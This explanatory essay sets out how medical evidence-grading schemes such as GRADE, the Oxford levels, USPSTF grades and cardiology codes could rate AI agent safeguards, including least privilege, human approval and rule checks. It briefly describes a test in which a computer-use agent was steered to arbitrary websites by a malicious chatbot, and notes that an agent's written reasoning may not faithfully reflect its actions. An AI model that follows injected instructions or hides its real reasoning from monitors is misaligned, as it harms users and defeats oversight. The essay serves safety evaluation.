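# Grading the evidence behind AI agent safety recommendations

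## What a grade of evidence says, and what agent safety guidance says now

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as calling tools, running code or sending messages. Its errors can therefore delete files, misdirect payments or disrupt other people's systems. Government agencies, industry bodies and companies now publish guidance on how to prevent such harm. Grading the evidence means rating how certain the support is for each piece of advice. Medical guideline panels have done this for decades, but writers of agent guidance have only begun to.

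One recommendation shows why the rating would be useful. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its first technical control is to limit an agent's access to information, systems and tools "to what is necessary to perform intended tasks", which security engineers call least privilege.

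The advice to limit an agent's access could rest on experiments, if someone ran the same agents with wide and with narrow access and counted the harmful actions. It could rest on incidents, if investigators found that agents did their damage through access they didn't need. It could rest on argument, since an agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach. Or it could rest on habit, because administrators restricted human employees' accounts long before agents existed and may have carried the rule over.

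The agencies write that incidents with agents highlight the importance of traditional security principles, and that their practices build on existing ones. They mark the item on access with the code PR.AA-05, which refers to a control in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security measures for organisations. The framework is also guidance, so the reference shows that the rule is well established in computer security, but not how much harm it prevents when the user is an agent.

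### Terms for describing evidence

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an agent. A recommendation advises someone to take or avoid a particular action in a particular situation. For example, least privilege is a safeguard, and "give a coding agent read-only access to the live database" is a recommendation to use it. The body of evidence for a claim is all the studies, tests and reports that bear on it.

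In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who or what receives a measure, then compare the outcomes. To test least privilege, they could give an agent several hundred tasks and randomly choose which ones it attempts with full access and which with restricted access. Since chance alone decides which tasks go in each group, a large difference in harm probably comes from the restriction.

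In an observational study, researchers compare groups that already differ. For example, they might count incidents at companies that restrict their agents and at companies that do not. But companies that restrict their agents may also employ better security staff, who could account for the whole difference in incidents.

In a systematic review, reviewers search for all the studies on one question using a method they fixed in advance, judge each study's quality, and summarise the results.

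A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance could have affected the result. Researchers usually calculate a 95% interval, using a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does harm in 20 of 200 runs with full access and in 10 of 200 runs with restricted access. The estimated benefit is 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 10. The data are compatible with the restriction doing nothing or removing nearly all the harm. With 2,000 runs in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 3.4 and 6.6 points, and it is no longer reasonable to conclude that the restriction does nothing.

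### Four ratings that are easy to confuse

Readers of safety guidance meet several kinds of rating, often in similar letters or colours. They answer different questions.

| Rating | Question it answers | Applied to least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of evidence | How confident can one be that the true effect lies close to the estimate, or on the stated side of a threshold? | How sure is it that narrower access reduces harmful actions? |
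| Strength of recommendation | How firmly should people follow the advice, given its certainty, benefits, harms, costs and the values at stake? | Should every organisation restrict access, or only some? |
| Severity of the risk | How bad would the harm be? | What could the agent destroy with the access it has now? |
| Grade of a company or its policy | How well does this organisation, or its written policy, deal with safety? | Does this company restrict its own agents? |

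Severity is probably the rating that people most often mistake for certainty, because a frightening risk makes any remedy look well founded. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. In its worked case, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an agent's error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos's agent now resolves password resets alone, proposes repairs to failed connections for an engineer to approve, and never touches live deployments.

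Dayos can use the scores to identify where an error would do harm, but they are not evidence that sorting requests this way has reduced errors. The results IMDA gives for the project are about cost: a changeover in 45 days and a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees.

The strength of a recommendation differs from the certainty of its evidence because a measure that works can still be too burdensome. Requiring a person to approve every agent action would very likely stop some harmful ones. Yet IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and warns that approvers suffer from alert fatigue and come to over-trust a system that has performed well. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reduces this burden by default: it can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or make network requests. A panel could be highly certain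 that approval prevents harm and still recommend it only for some actions.

Grades of companies are the most visible of the four. A panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies from A to F for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) and Mistral last with an F (0.33). The indicators include bug bounties, watermarks and the quality of whistleblowing policies. A good mark in such an index means that the panel approved of what a company does. It doesn't measure how strong the evidence is that bug bounties or watermarks prevent harm, so a company could earn an A for diligently applying measures that nobody has tested.

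The panel sometimes discussed whether methods work. Reviewers questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and on reading models' written reasoning, saying that "detection is not prevention". They were judging the support for these safeguards, but as part of an assessment of companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes averaged scores and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much that doubt affected the scores.

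*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) comes closer to grading evidence. It proposes a way to grade safety frameworks, which are companies' written policies for keeping the risks from their most capable systems, chiefly catastrophic risks, at an acceptable level. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that make the criteria concrete. Under the credibility criterion, graders ask whether clear causal pathways link the parts of the policy to lower risk, whether empirical evidence supports those pathways, and whether relevant experts find them credible.

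Those are the right questions, but the unit being graded is too large for a reader who wants to know about one safeguard. A single credibility mark covers a policy's threat models, risk thresholds, tests and safeguards, so a B could hide the difference between a well-tested measure and a guess. Alaga and colleagues see a related problem with giving a policy a single overall grade. They advise against it partly because a policy with an F for both credibility and robustness should not win praise for an A on everything else.

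### What current guidance states about its evidence

The joint US document lists ten technical controls under its first practice, none with a statement of certainty. Eight carry codes for controls in the Cybersecurity Framework. One, on having a policy for defined incident scenarios, cites only NIST's guide to incident response. The remaining one, on giving agents instructions that clearly set out the scope of the task, has no reference.

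All ten are imperatives, such as "limit", "provide", "build" and "test". Two include the words "where possible", but that refers to feasibility, not evidence. Someone with a small budget who had to choose between a strict list of permitted network addresses and better written instructions couldn't tell from the wording whether either has firmer support, though one may well have. Advice without a rating can still rest on excellent evidence, and NIST, NSA and CISA may have good grounds for every item.

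Singapore's framework is longer and has many more sources, but its recommendations have no certainty ratings either. IMDA mostly writes that organisations "should consider" a measure, and describes the contents as emerging best practices. Footnotes give some indication of the evidence behind a recommendation, but they mark consultants' advice and research findings in the same way. The recommendation on least privilege cites an article by the consultancy PwC. The one on making agents follow fixed procedures cites the ride-hailing company Grab's description of its own system, and the one on running agents in isolated environments cites a McKinsey playbook. A warning that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions cites research by Anthropic.

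Some claims about effectiveness have no footnote. IMDA advises organisations to prefer access controls, which make a forbidden tool impossible to call, over prompts that tell the agent not to call it. It adds that building a required sequence of steps into the software is more robust than instructing the agent to follow it. IMDA presents these claims as general knowledge. They are plausible, and someone could test them in an afternoon by running the same agent both ways.

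The framework also contains 15 case studies from companies and public bodies, and these differ a good deal in what they can support:

- Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In some runs the agent went to arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. IMDA suggests lists of permitted websites as one remedy. The test is direct evidence that the weakness exists, but the case study has no results from a second test with such a list in place.
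- Terminal 3, a data privacy company, keeps salaries and bank details in protected hardware and never sends them to its payroll agent. The case study concludes that the risk of the agent leaking them "is eliminated by design". This is an argument from how the system works, with no measurement of leaks.
- GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. It then used what it had learned to plan a wider release. That is experience from a real deployment, without a comparison group.

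So one document combines an experiment, an argument, a report of experience and recommendations based on common practice, without labelling which is which. The case studies probably favour successes as well. IMDA's invitation for further submissions asks for deployments that demonstrate one of the framework's four dimensions, as practical examples of responsible use, so a company whose approval step failed to stop an agent has little reason to respond.

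The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) launched a different type of list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. OWASP describes it as a globally peer-reviewed framework that identifies the most critical security risks to agents, developed with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. "Most critical" is a ranking of risks. The number of contributors is some evidence that people who know the field agree, which is worth something, but it doesn't show what each of them had seen. In the launch announcement, Tal Skverer, head of research at the security company Astrix, observed that agentic systems in production were still in their early stages. The contributors therefore had only a short record of real use to draw on.

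NIST is also extending its catalogue of attacks on AI to cover agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is a draft open for comment until 18 December 2026. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations, but the categories listed in its abstract cover only the attacks and do not include how strong the evidence is that a mitigation works.

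In its announcement bulletin, NIST (2026) says the draft followed an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and research by the agency's own specialists. That is a respectable basis for a taxonomy, but for any one mitigation it matters a great deal whether the support came from published experiments or from a conversation.

More guidance is coming, and it may have the same problem. In January 2026 NIST (2026) asked developers, deployers and security researchers for material to inform voluntary guidelines on agent security, including ways to constrain and monitor an agent's access. It encouraged them to send concrete examples, best practices, case studies and recommendations from their own experience. Such material can show that a safeguard is workable and sometimes that it caught something. But it seldom shows what would have happened without the safeguard, so it is rarely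 enough to establish that the safeguard is effective.

### Why medicine is the usual model

Doctors faced this problem earlier, when a guideline might recommend screening every patient for a disease without stating whether the advice was based on trials or a committee's custom. In 1979 a Canadian task force on routine health examinations began to label its recommendations by the kind of study that supported them, and many other schemes followed. The most widely used today is GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low.

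A good reason to copy medicine's approach to grading evidence is that medical researchers have studied how well it works. They have measured how often two people grading the same evidence reach the same level, and checked whether conclusions with a high grade hold up when new trials are done. The results are mixed, but anyone designing a scheme for agents can learn from them which parts are likely to cause trouble. Agents will also bring some new problems. An aspirin tablet contains the same compound that patients took in trials decades ago, whereas a company can replace the model inside an agent within weeks of the test that supported a recommendation.

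## Choosing a scheme: how the medical systems differ

A medical grade may describe one study, the whole body of evidence on a question, or a panel's final recommendation. Schemes often use the same letters for all three, so anyone writing agent guidance needs to know which one a label describes before borrowing it.

Four well-known schemes differ in what they grade and how they present it. GRADE rates bodies of evidence and then recommendations. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (OCEBM) publishes levels of evidence for individual studies and reviews. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of volunteer experts on screening and other prevention, gives each recommendation a letter grade. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association print two codes beside each recommendation, one rating the recommendation and one rating the evidence behind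 it.

### GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) dates from 2004, and its rules accumulated over two decades across many papers. In 2025 a group of GRADE methodologists restated the essentials in seven papers in The BMJ, under the name Core GRADE. The wider GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed the series.

Graders begin with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains this format in detail. Graders then gather the studies in a systematic review and rate the evidence for each outcome at one of four levels. The meanings in the table follow GRADE's standard definitions, which the *Protocol for the practice guideline for traditional Chinese medicine preventive treatment* reproduces. The wording for readers comes from *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

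| Certainty | Meaning | Wording for readers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Graders are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but may be substantially different | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | Confidence is limited, and the true effect may be substantially different | The treatment may improve the outcome |
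| Very low | Graders have very little confidence, and the true effect is probably substantially different | It is very uncertain whether the treatment improves the outcome |

In Core GRADE, graders rate certainty relative to a threshold. They choose either "no effect" or the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would regard as important. The same trials can therefore give high certainty that a drug prevents some deaths but only moderate certainty that it prevents enough to matter.

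Randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low. Non-randomised studies start lower because hidden differences between the groups can persist even after statistical adjustment (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). Studies with no comparison group nearly always drop to very low. Graders can rate down from the starting level for five reasons.

Graders classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias. They check, for example, whether the researchers could foresee who would get the treatment, whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received it, and how many results are missing. If high-risk studies carry most of the statistical weight (the suggested cut-offs are 55% and 65%), graders usually lower their rating of the evidence.

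If there is also a good deal of low-risk evidence, reviewers compare the low-risk studies with the high-risk ones. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the low-risk trials and by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials, so the reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone. In a review of colostrum for premature infants, both groups of trials had similar results, which suggested that the risk of error from flawed methods had not led to actual error, and the reviewers used all the trials. Neither team rated down the evidence.

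Graders judge **inconsistency** by how far apart the studies' estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and which side of the chosen threshold they fall on. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 13 trials of local painkillers after knee replacement. Twelve favoured the treatment, so the evidence that it reduces pain at all is consistent, although the size of the effect varied widely. But if a reduction must be at least 10 points on a 100-point scale to count as important, eight trials reached the threshold and five did not, so graders would rate down. They do not rate down a single study for inconsistency, since there are no other results to compare it with.

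To judge **imprecision**, graders check whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold. A review of steroids for pneumonia estimated 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. A panel with a threshold of 5 fewer deaths would not rate down, but a panel with a threshold of 10 would. If the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, graders usually rate down two levels.

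Evidence from small samples can lose a level even when the confidence interval stays on one side, because early trials with very large effects often fail to replicate. Guyatt and colleagues advise a check whenever the relative risk reduction exceeds roughly 30 to 40%. Graders calculate how many participants one properly planned trial would need to detect a modest effect, and rate the evidence down if all the studies together have fewer.

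**Indirectness** means that the studies don't match the question in their participants, treatment, the alternative they compared it with, or outcome. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about surrogate outcomes, which researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

Evidence can become less direct over time. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. The omicron variant then emerged with changes to the protein these drugs bind to, and in laboratory tests the drugs neutralised it much less effectively. The guideline panel concluded that the trials were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the drugs.

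Indirect evidence can also be better than direct evidence. Reviewers comparing mechanical and tissue heart valves in dialysis patients found only very low certainty direct evidence on bleeding. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, which found that it roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. The reviewers still had moderate certainty in this evidence after rating it down for indirectness.

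**Publication bias.** Researchers, journals and sponsors sometimes leave unfavourable results unpublished. One investigation looked at 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Graders can rarely count the missing studies, so Guyatt and colleagues suggest rating evidence down when graders strongly suspect publication bias, for instance when all the available studies are small and industry sponsors ran most of them.

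Graders can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence, usually because the effect is large. They measure this by the relative risk, which is the risk with the measure divided by the risk without it. A value above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating one level, and a value above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two, because hidden differences between groups seldom produce effects of that size. Graders consider this only if the studies are otherwise sound and the estimate is precise. Observational studies of cot death qualified for a one-level increase because the odds were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts.

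Graders may also rate up if larger doses of the treatment go with larger effects, though that pattern can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common the more coffee people drank, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* also lets graders rate up when studies find an effect that the remaining biases would probably have hidden. Core GRADE leaves this reason out.

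Each of these steps involves some judgment. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions*, a reviewer objects that GRADE makes the evidence from a single small trial with very few events look too certain. Guyatt, the lead author of the series, replies that a rating should match the graders' educated overall judgment, and that if it comes out too high, they should look again at the sample size, the risk of bias or possible unpublished studies. That protects against absurd results, but it also means the steps partly document a judgment graders have already made.

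Reviewers rate each outcome separately, because a trial may record deaths reliably but lack quality-of-life data for half its participants. They then present a table showing the certainty for every outcome and the reasons for raising or lowering it, according to summary points reproduced by the health information network HIFA (2025).

The panel decides on the strength of the recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. It makes a strong recommendation if the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one if the balance is less clear. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) puts benefits, harms, burdens, certainty and patients' values first. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity come second, and matter most when the panel advises on a whole population. Low certainty still leads to a conditional recommendation in all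 but special circumstances.

### The Oxford levels

Someone who uses the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence* (2009) looks up a study's design in a table and reads off its level. The table has separate columns for questions about treatment, prognosis, diagnosis, how common a condition is, and economics. For treatments the levels are:

- **Level 1:** systematic reviews of randomised trials with consistent results (1a), single trials with a narrow confidence interval (1b), and "all or none" results (1c), as when every patient died before a treatment existed and some now survive.
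- **Level 2:** cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not receive a treatment, and randomised trials of low quality.
- **Level 3:** case-control studies, which start from people who did and did not suffer an outcome and look back at their treatment.
- **Level 4:** case series, and poor cohort or case-control studies.
- **Level 5:** expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal, or opinion that rests on physiology, laboratory work or first principles.

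A user can add a minus sign to a single result with a wide confidence interval or to a review whose studies disagree worryingly.

Each recommendation then receives a grade from A to D, based on the levels of its evidence. Consistent level 1 studies give an A, and consistent level 2 or 3 studies give a B. Level 5 evidence or inconclusive studies of any level give a D. No panel weighs harms, costs or values, so the grade describes only the evidence, even though it looks like a measure of how firmly to act.

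*The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) dropped the recommendation grades and simplified the rest. When the question is whether a treatment helps, a systematic review of randomised trials is level 1. A single randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect, is level 2. A non-randomised study with a comparison group is level 3, case series and case-control studies are level 4, and reasoning from mechanism is level 5. Expert opinion no longer appears. A footnote allows users to lower the level for poor quality, imprecision, indirectness, inconsistency or a very small effect, and to raise it for a large effect, but doesn't specify by how much.

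The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine describes its 2011 table as a rule of thumb for clinicians who have a few minutes to find the best available evidence. They start at level 1 and move down only if they find nothing.

The centre warns that a clinician might stop at a favourable systematic review from a biased organisation and never reach a large, careful trial that found no benefit. More levels would reduce such errors but make the table too slow to use, so the centre relies on users' judgment. It acknowledges, however, that hierarchies encourage people to stop using their judgment.

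### The Preventive Services Task Force's letters

The USPSTF grades a recommendation about a preventive service, such as screening adults for a disease. Its reviewers set out the chain of steps from the service to better health and judge the evidence for each link. Task force members then decide how certain they are about the service as a whole and how large its net benefit is, meaning its benefits minus its harms. They do not take cost into account. The letter depends on both judgments:

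| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate net benefit | Small net benefit | No net benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The task force recommends services graded A or B. For a C, it advises clinicians to offer the service selectively, according to their own judgment and the patient's preferences. It recommends against services graded D. An I means that the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms, so the task force makes no recommendation for or against the service. A service supported only by expert opinion or a plausible mechanism would normally get an I.

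Task force members judge certainty and benefit separately but combine them into one published letter. A reader who sees only a B has to check the accompanying text to learn whether the task force is highly certain of a moderate benefit or moderately certain of a substantial one.

People can disagree about whether to give a recommendation or an I grade. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter to The BMJ, objects to the task force's B grade for breast cancer screening. It argues that the trials lacked suitable control groups and that an I would better reflect the uncertainty about benefit.

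### The cardiology codes

American cardiology guidelines give each recommendation a class, which indicates how firmly to act on it, and a level of evidence. Class 1 is for measures whose benefits greatly exceed their risks, and its recommendations use phrases such as "is recommended". Class 2a uses "is reasonable" and class 2b "may be reasonable". Class 3 covers measures that have no benefit and measures that do harm, with a separate label for each.

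The levels combine study design and quality. Level A requires high-quality evidence from more than one randomised trial, or comparable evidence, such as one trial with results confirmed by a high-quality patient registry. B-R is moderate-quality evidence from randomised trials, and B-NR is moderate-quality evidence from well-conducted non-randomised studies. C-LD (limited data) covers studies with flaws in design or execution, and studies of mechanisms in people. C-EO is expert consensus based on clinical experience.

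The committee chooses the class and the level independently, so any class can go with any level. A class 1 recommendation at level C-EO means "do this, although only expert consensus supports it". The two cardiology bodies defend such pairings by arguing that many important clinical questions are not suited to trials. Under GRADE, the same evidence would usually lead to a conditional recommendation.

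### One body of evidence under all four schemes

Suppose three studies, all invented here, examine whether an agent destroys less data when a person must approve its deletions. In the first randomised trial, the agent destroyed data in 6 of 150 tasks with approval and 18 of 150 without. In the second randomised trial, it destroyed data in 15 of 150 tasks with approval and 10 of 150 without. The third study is a cohort study of 40,000 tasks, half at companies that require approval and half at companies that do not. Agents destroyed data in 2.4% of tasks with approval and 4% without, a relative risk of 0.6.

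One trial found less data loss with approval, and the other found more. Together, they suggest that approval prevents data loss in 2.3 of every 100 tasks, but the 95% interval runs from 6.7 fewer losses per 100 tasks to 2 more.

| Scheme | What receives the label | Label for the evidence | Label for the advice | Are certainty and strength separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | The body of evidence for each outcome, then the recommendation | Low | Conditional | Yes, though low certainty limits strength |
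| Oxford 2009 | Each study or review, then the recommendation | 1b− for each trial, 2b for the cohort study | D | No, the grade follows from the levels |
| Oxford 2011 | The best available study or review | Level 2 or 3 | None | The scheme has no measure of strength |
| USPSTF | The recommendation | Low certainty | I (no recommendation) | Judged separately, published as one letter |
| Cardiology | The recommendation and the evidence behind it | B-NR | Probably 2b | Yes, fully |

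Under GRADE, the trials start at high certainty. Graders rate them down once for inconsistency and at least once for imprecision, which leaves low certainty at best. If they regard 2 extra losses per 100 tasks as an important harm, they would probably rate the trials down to very low. The cohort study starts at low and stays there if it has no serious flaws, because a relative risk of 0.6 is not a large enough effect to raise it. Graders would probably rely on the cohort study and write that approval "may" reduce data loss. If the relative risk had been 0.4, they could have rated the study up to moderate and written "likely".

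The Oxford 2009 labels look better than GRADE's for the individual trials but worse for the recommendation. Each trial is level 1 because of its design, with a minus sign for its wide interval, and the disagreement between the trials lowers the recommendation to a D. However, someone who found only the cohort study would call it level 2b and could award a B. The 2011 table puts the trials at level 1 if someone has reviewed them systematically and at level 2 if not. The user then lowers the level for inconsistency and imprecision, but the footnote doesn't specify by how much.

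The task force would probably issue an I, because it has no grade for a tentative recommendation on weak evidence. Members who trusted the cohort study might judge the certainty moderate, which would allow a B or a C. A cardiology committee could classify the same study as B-NR, because level B accepts well-conducted non-randomised research even if the effect is not large. The committee would then choose the class by its own judgment, and 2b ("may be reasonable") seems most likely.

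So different schemes can grade the same three studies "low", "D", "I" and "B-NR". Most of the difference comes from how each scheme treats a large non-randomised study and from what a panel does when it is unsure. Much of the rest is vocabulary. The letter B can mean moderate certainty in a guideline that uses GRADE, a recommendation supported by consistent level 2 or 3 studies in Oxford's 2009 scheme, advice to provide a service from the USPSTF, or moderate-quality evidence in cardiology. Anyone who uses letters to grade agent safeguards should define them on the same page.

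### What each choice gains and costs

The Oxford 2011 levels are among the quickest to apply. One person can read a paper on an agent safeguard and assign it a level in minutes, which suits a security team that has to decide this week. The drawback is that a level mostly reflects the type of study. A randomised test on 50 toy tasks would start at level 2, while a careful comparison of real deployments would start at level 3. A hurried user may miss the footnote that allows these levels to be adjusted for factors such as study quality.

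GRADE takes far more work. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine says that it takes time to master and is of limited use without an existing systematic review. For most agent safeguards, guidance writers would have to do that review themselves. They could shorten the review, but methodologists are reluctant to shorten the grading. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024), in advice on rapid reviews for the medical review network Cochrane, recommend applying GRADE in full if time and resources allow.

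In return, readers can see why a panel chose its rating. If the panel lowered the rating because every test used a surrogate outcome, for example, readers can disagree with that step alone. They also learn what kind of study would raise the rating. A USPSTF letter or Oxford level alone conveys none of this. The cardiology codes do better because they show when a strong recommendation is based on weak evidence, but they don't explain why the evidence is weak.

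Critics object that GRADE is too complex and that it favours randomised trials. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), the introduction to the BMJ series, largely concedes the first point. It acknowledges that twenty years of separate papers left users with out-of-date and poorly organised guidance, and offers the series as a concise replacement. The series is easier to follow, with flow charts and fewer thresholds, but it still runs to seven papers, and graders still have to judge where to set each cut-off.

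Guyatt and colleagues answer the point about trials with their rules for rating up. They note that insulin worked so clearly for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile. They also accept high certainty without a comparison group for harms that only treated people can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Perforation hardly ever happens otherwise, so the procedure must have caused nearly all of these injuries.

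This answers the common objection that GRADE dismisses all other evidence, and the Oxford centre agrees. But it doesn't help studies that find ordinary effects. A sound cohort study with a relative risk of 0.6 stays at low certainty even if it includes thousands of cases, as in the example of approvals. A guideline writer who thinks that too harsh may prefer the cardiology levels, where the same study is graded B. The BMJ letter makes the opposite complaint, that people use GRADE to lend credibility to badly designed trials.

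The preference for trials causes fewer problems in agent safety than in medicine. A drug trial can take years and cost millions, and for some treatments it would be unethical, whereas a randomised test of an agent safeguard may take only days. Such tests would start at high certainty under GRADE, but graders would then rate many of them down for indirectness, because a simulated office differs from a real one. Incident reports usually have no comparison group, so they rate even lower, at very low certainty in GRADE and level 4 in Oxford's tables, although they may be the only record of what agents do in real use.

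For guidance that many organisations will follow, GRADE is probably worth the effort, because its reasons for rating down describe the weaknesses readers most need to know about. The Oxford 2011 levels are a sensible way to sort the literature beforehand. The task force's I statement is worth borrowing under any scheme, since the evidence on some agent safeguards may well be insufficient to advise for or against them.

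## Writing the recommendation as a claim that can be graded

"Monitor your agents" is common advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian government and its international partners, includes continuous monitoring among the controls that organisations need. But nobody can grade the advice as worded, because it doesn't specify what would count as evidence for or against it. One reader may take monitoring to mean a log that staff read after an incident, and another may take it to mean a second AI model that checks every action and blocks the dangerous ones. If the blocking model failed in a trial, that would be almost no evidence about whether the log works.

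### A question template for agents

Medical reviewers avoid this problem by filling in GRADE's four-part question before they look for studies. The template needs some additions for agents.

| Part of the question | Medical example | For an agent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with pneumonia | Which agents, doing which tasks? |
| Intervention | Corticosteroids | Which safeguard, configured how? |
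| Comparison | No corticosteroids | What would the organisation do otherwise? |
| Outcome | Death | Which harm? |
| Period | Length of follow-up | Over how many tasks, or how many months? |
| Attacker | No equivalent | Is someone trying to make the agent do harm? |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) used an extended version of the template that adds "context", but only to decide which publications to include in its literature review, not to assess whether a safeguard works.

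*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) shows why each part matters. The experiment added fixed rule checks to agents in tau2-bench, a simulated customer service test. The checks compare a proposed change with the database and reject it if company policy forbids it. On airline tasks, they raised the success rate of an agent running GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden changes, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that chance could explain. A claim about "customer service agents" would hide the difference between the airline and retail results.

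The population also includes the software that runs the model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a test that an agent passes only if it completes the required checks before it acts. Claude-5 passed 67.2% of cases in one software harness and 63.4% in another.

"Rule checks" describes the intervention too broadly. When Reddy and colleagues audited their rule checks, they found that the cancellation check had blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check had blocked 42, only 2 of them correctly. Vague descriptions have caused similar trouble in medicine. Guyatt and colleagues report that trials of cardiac rehabilitation described their programmes so poorly that clinics provided something substantially different from what had worked.

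The question should also specify whether it concerns the safeguard as designed or as people use it in practice. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants, an invitation to colonoscopy screening reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but many people who were invited didn't attend. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for those who did. A health ministry planning a programme would want the 18% figure, while a patient would want the 45% figure. The same distinction applies to human approval of agent actions, because a reviewer who reads every request may catch far more problems than one who has been clicking "approve" for hours.

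A weak comparison can make almost any measure look good. Guyatt and colleagues cite a survey of 453 cancer drug trials in China, 60 of which gave the control group a treatment that was not the best available. Reddy and colleagues compared agents that had rule checks with agents that had only the written policy. They did not test whether stressing the same rules in the agent's instructions would work as well, so their result doesn't show whether checks work better than good instructions.

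The period can change the size of an effect. GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of the airline tasks on a single try, but only 8.0% on all five tries. With the checks, it completed 42.0% and 26.0%. The checks therefore added about 12 percentage points for an organisation that cares about average performance, and 18 points for one that needs the agent to get the same job right every time.

Whether the tests include deceptive users also matters. In one airline task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16. Tests with only honest users would not have shown most of that difference.

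### What the grade attaches to

Graders rate certainty relative to a threshold, so each rating applies to a specific statement about the effect, which GRADE users call the target. "The safeguard reduces harm" and "the safeguard reduces harm by at least 5 percentage points" are different targets.

Once graders have chosen a threshold for importance, Guyatt and colleagues advise them to estimate the effect in absolute terms, because halving a risk could mean going from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. Graders then rate their certainty that the effect is important if the estimate is beyond the threshold, or that it is unimportant if the estimate falls short.

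Reddy and colleagues also tested their checks with a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain of 10.4 points with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 20.8. The table shows how graders would rate this one result against three thresholds if they had no other doubts about the study.

| Threshold | Target | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
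| No effect | The checks raise success | No | High | "raise success" |
| 5 points | The checks raise success by at least 5 points | Yes | Moderate | "likely raise success by an important amount" |
| 15 points | The checks raise success by less than 15 points | Yes | Moderate | "likely have little or no important effect" |

A reader who saw only "high" or "moderate" could not tell these statements apart, and the last two seem to contradict each other unless the threshold is printed beside them. Real graders would probably rate all three lower, because Reddy and colleagues ran each task only five times with this model, did not repeat the experiment, and call the result suggestive.

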